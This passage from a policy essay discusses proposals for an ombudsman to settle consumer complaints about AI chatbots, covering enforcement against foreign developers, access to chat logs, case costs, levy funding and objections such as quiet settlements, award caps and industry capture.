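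The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) suggested piloting an ombudsman. It would help people resolve complaints in sectors with no formal system for doing so, refer them to the right regulator when it could not help, and tell the government what harms people were reporting. The institute also wanted the ombudsman to have a mandate to represent individuals. That would help someone who doesn't know which law applies, but a body that represents one side cannot also credibly decide the case. The pilot would therefore work better as an advice service than as a judge.

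The Australian consumer group CHOICE, in its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper*, asked for a digital ombudsman that could rule on complaints, including those about AI. In March 2026 Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house, proposed an AI commissioner who would consider complaints about automated decisions and help settle disputes before they reached court. The commissioner's tasks, as listed by www1.ru (2026), include making recommendations to government bodies but not ordering compensation.

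No country appears to have a general AI ombudsman that can make a developer pay a user. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for an AI bill and a new regulator. It found that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, which are often less able to prevent the harm. The government made no commitments by its deadline for replying, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

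### What an ombudsman would need against a developer

British banks obey the Financial Ombudsman Service partly because they need the regulator's permission to operate, whereas chatbot developers need no such permission. If an American developer with no British assets ignored an award, the user would have to ask an American court to enforce it, which could cost far more than the award. Legislators could require large developers to register, appoint a local representative and accept the ombudsman's decisions before selling subscriptions in the country.

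The ombudsman would also need the developer's logs. Appeals Centre Europe received the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Platforms can ignore its default decisions, so these put little pressure on them. If the ombudsman's default decisions bound the developer and carried a fee, withholding the logs would usually cost more than producing them. The developer would have to preserve a conversation once the user complained about it, even if it normally deleted chats after 30 days.

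Many complaints would need no technical expertise, because an investigator can check a subscription charge or read a ban notice without understanding the model. But if someone claimed that a chatbot gives dangerous answers unusually often, specialists would have to test the version that person had used and look at other users' conversations under strict confidentiality. One team could do this for every complainant, while claimants who sued separately would each have to pay an expert.

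Cost is a harder problem. The Financial Ombudsman Service spends about £1,175 on each case it resolves. If one in a hundred of the 2.7 million Australians affected by the Copilot price rise complained to a body with the same costs, that body would spend about £32 million deciding claims worth A$1.35 million in total. Because Microsoft sent everyone much the same emails, it would do much better to investigate one complaint and order the same refund for all customers in that position. It would need the power to make decisions for people who have not complained, which the British service lacks.

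A levy could pay for the permanent staff, and additional case fees could give developers a reason to fix problems early. The ombudsman should be able to refer recurring problems to a regulator that can require changes to the product, as the British service already does with the financial regulator. An AI ombudsman in Britain would have no obvious regulator to refer them to, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

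### Objections to settling these disputes outside court

An ombudsman scheme can let a company buy off the few people who complain without compensating the others it harmed. Publicity reduces this risk, and the Financial Ombudsman Service publishes ombudsmen's final decisions and half-yearly complaint figures for individual firms. But a firm that settles at the investigator's stage avoids a published decision, so a developer under a similar scheme could quietly refund everyone who complained about a faulty feature and keep selling it.

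The limit on awards is also a problem for the worst injuries, because £455,000 might not cover a lifetime of care. Accepting an award in such a case can be a costly mistake. In *Clark v In Focus* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a couple who had accepted the ombudsman's maximum award, then £100,000, had given up the right to sue their financial adviser for the rest of their loss.

Critics add that ombudsmen do not create precedent. Their decisions bind neither courts nor later ombudsmen, so even thousands of decisions would not settle whether a chatbot is a product. Small tribunals' decisions are not binding precedent either, yet lawyers in many countries cite *Moffatt* because the tribunal published its reasons. The Financial Ombudsman Service's rules have long allowed a firm to ask for a test case in court when a complaint raises an important legal question, if the firm undertakes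 to pay the customer's reasonable costs. A similar rule would suit AI because a developer can afford a test case much more easily than a user can.

Industry funding raises the fear that a complaint body will come to serve the companies it judges. Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. There is little sign that this made the centre lenient. When it reviewed Instagram's decisions to leave up reported posts, it disagreed with Meta 71% of the time, and it has publicly criticised the company for withholding evidence.

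A compulsory levy is safer than private arbitration, where the company chooses the provider. But while the British service received complaints about 3,322 financial businesses last year, an AI ombudsman might depend on three or four developers for most of its budget. Those developers would have a strong interest in keeping the budget small, so legislators should not let them negotiate the levy with the ombudsman each year.
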